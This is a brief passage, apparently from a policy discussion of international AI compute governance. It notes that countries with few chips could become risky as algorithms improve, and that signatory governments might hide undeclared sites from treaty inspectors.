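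Even countries with few chips could cause trouble later, once better algorithms make small clusters dangerous. A government that signed only to avoid sanctions might let inspectors into the sites they asked to see but not tell them about any others.
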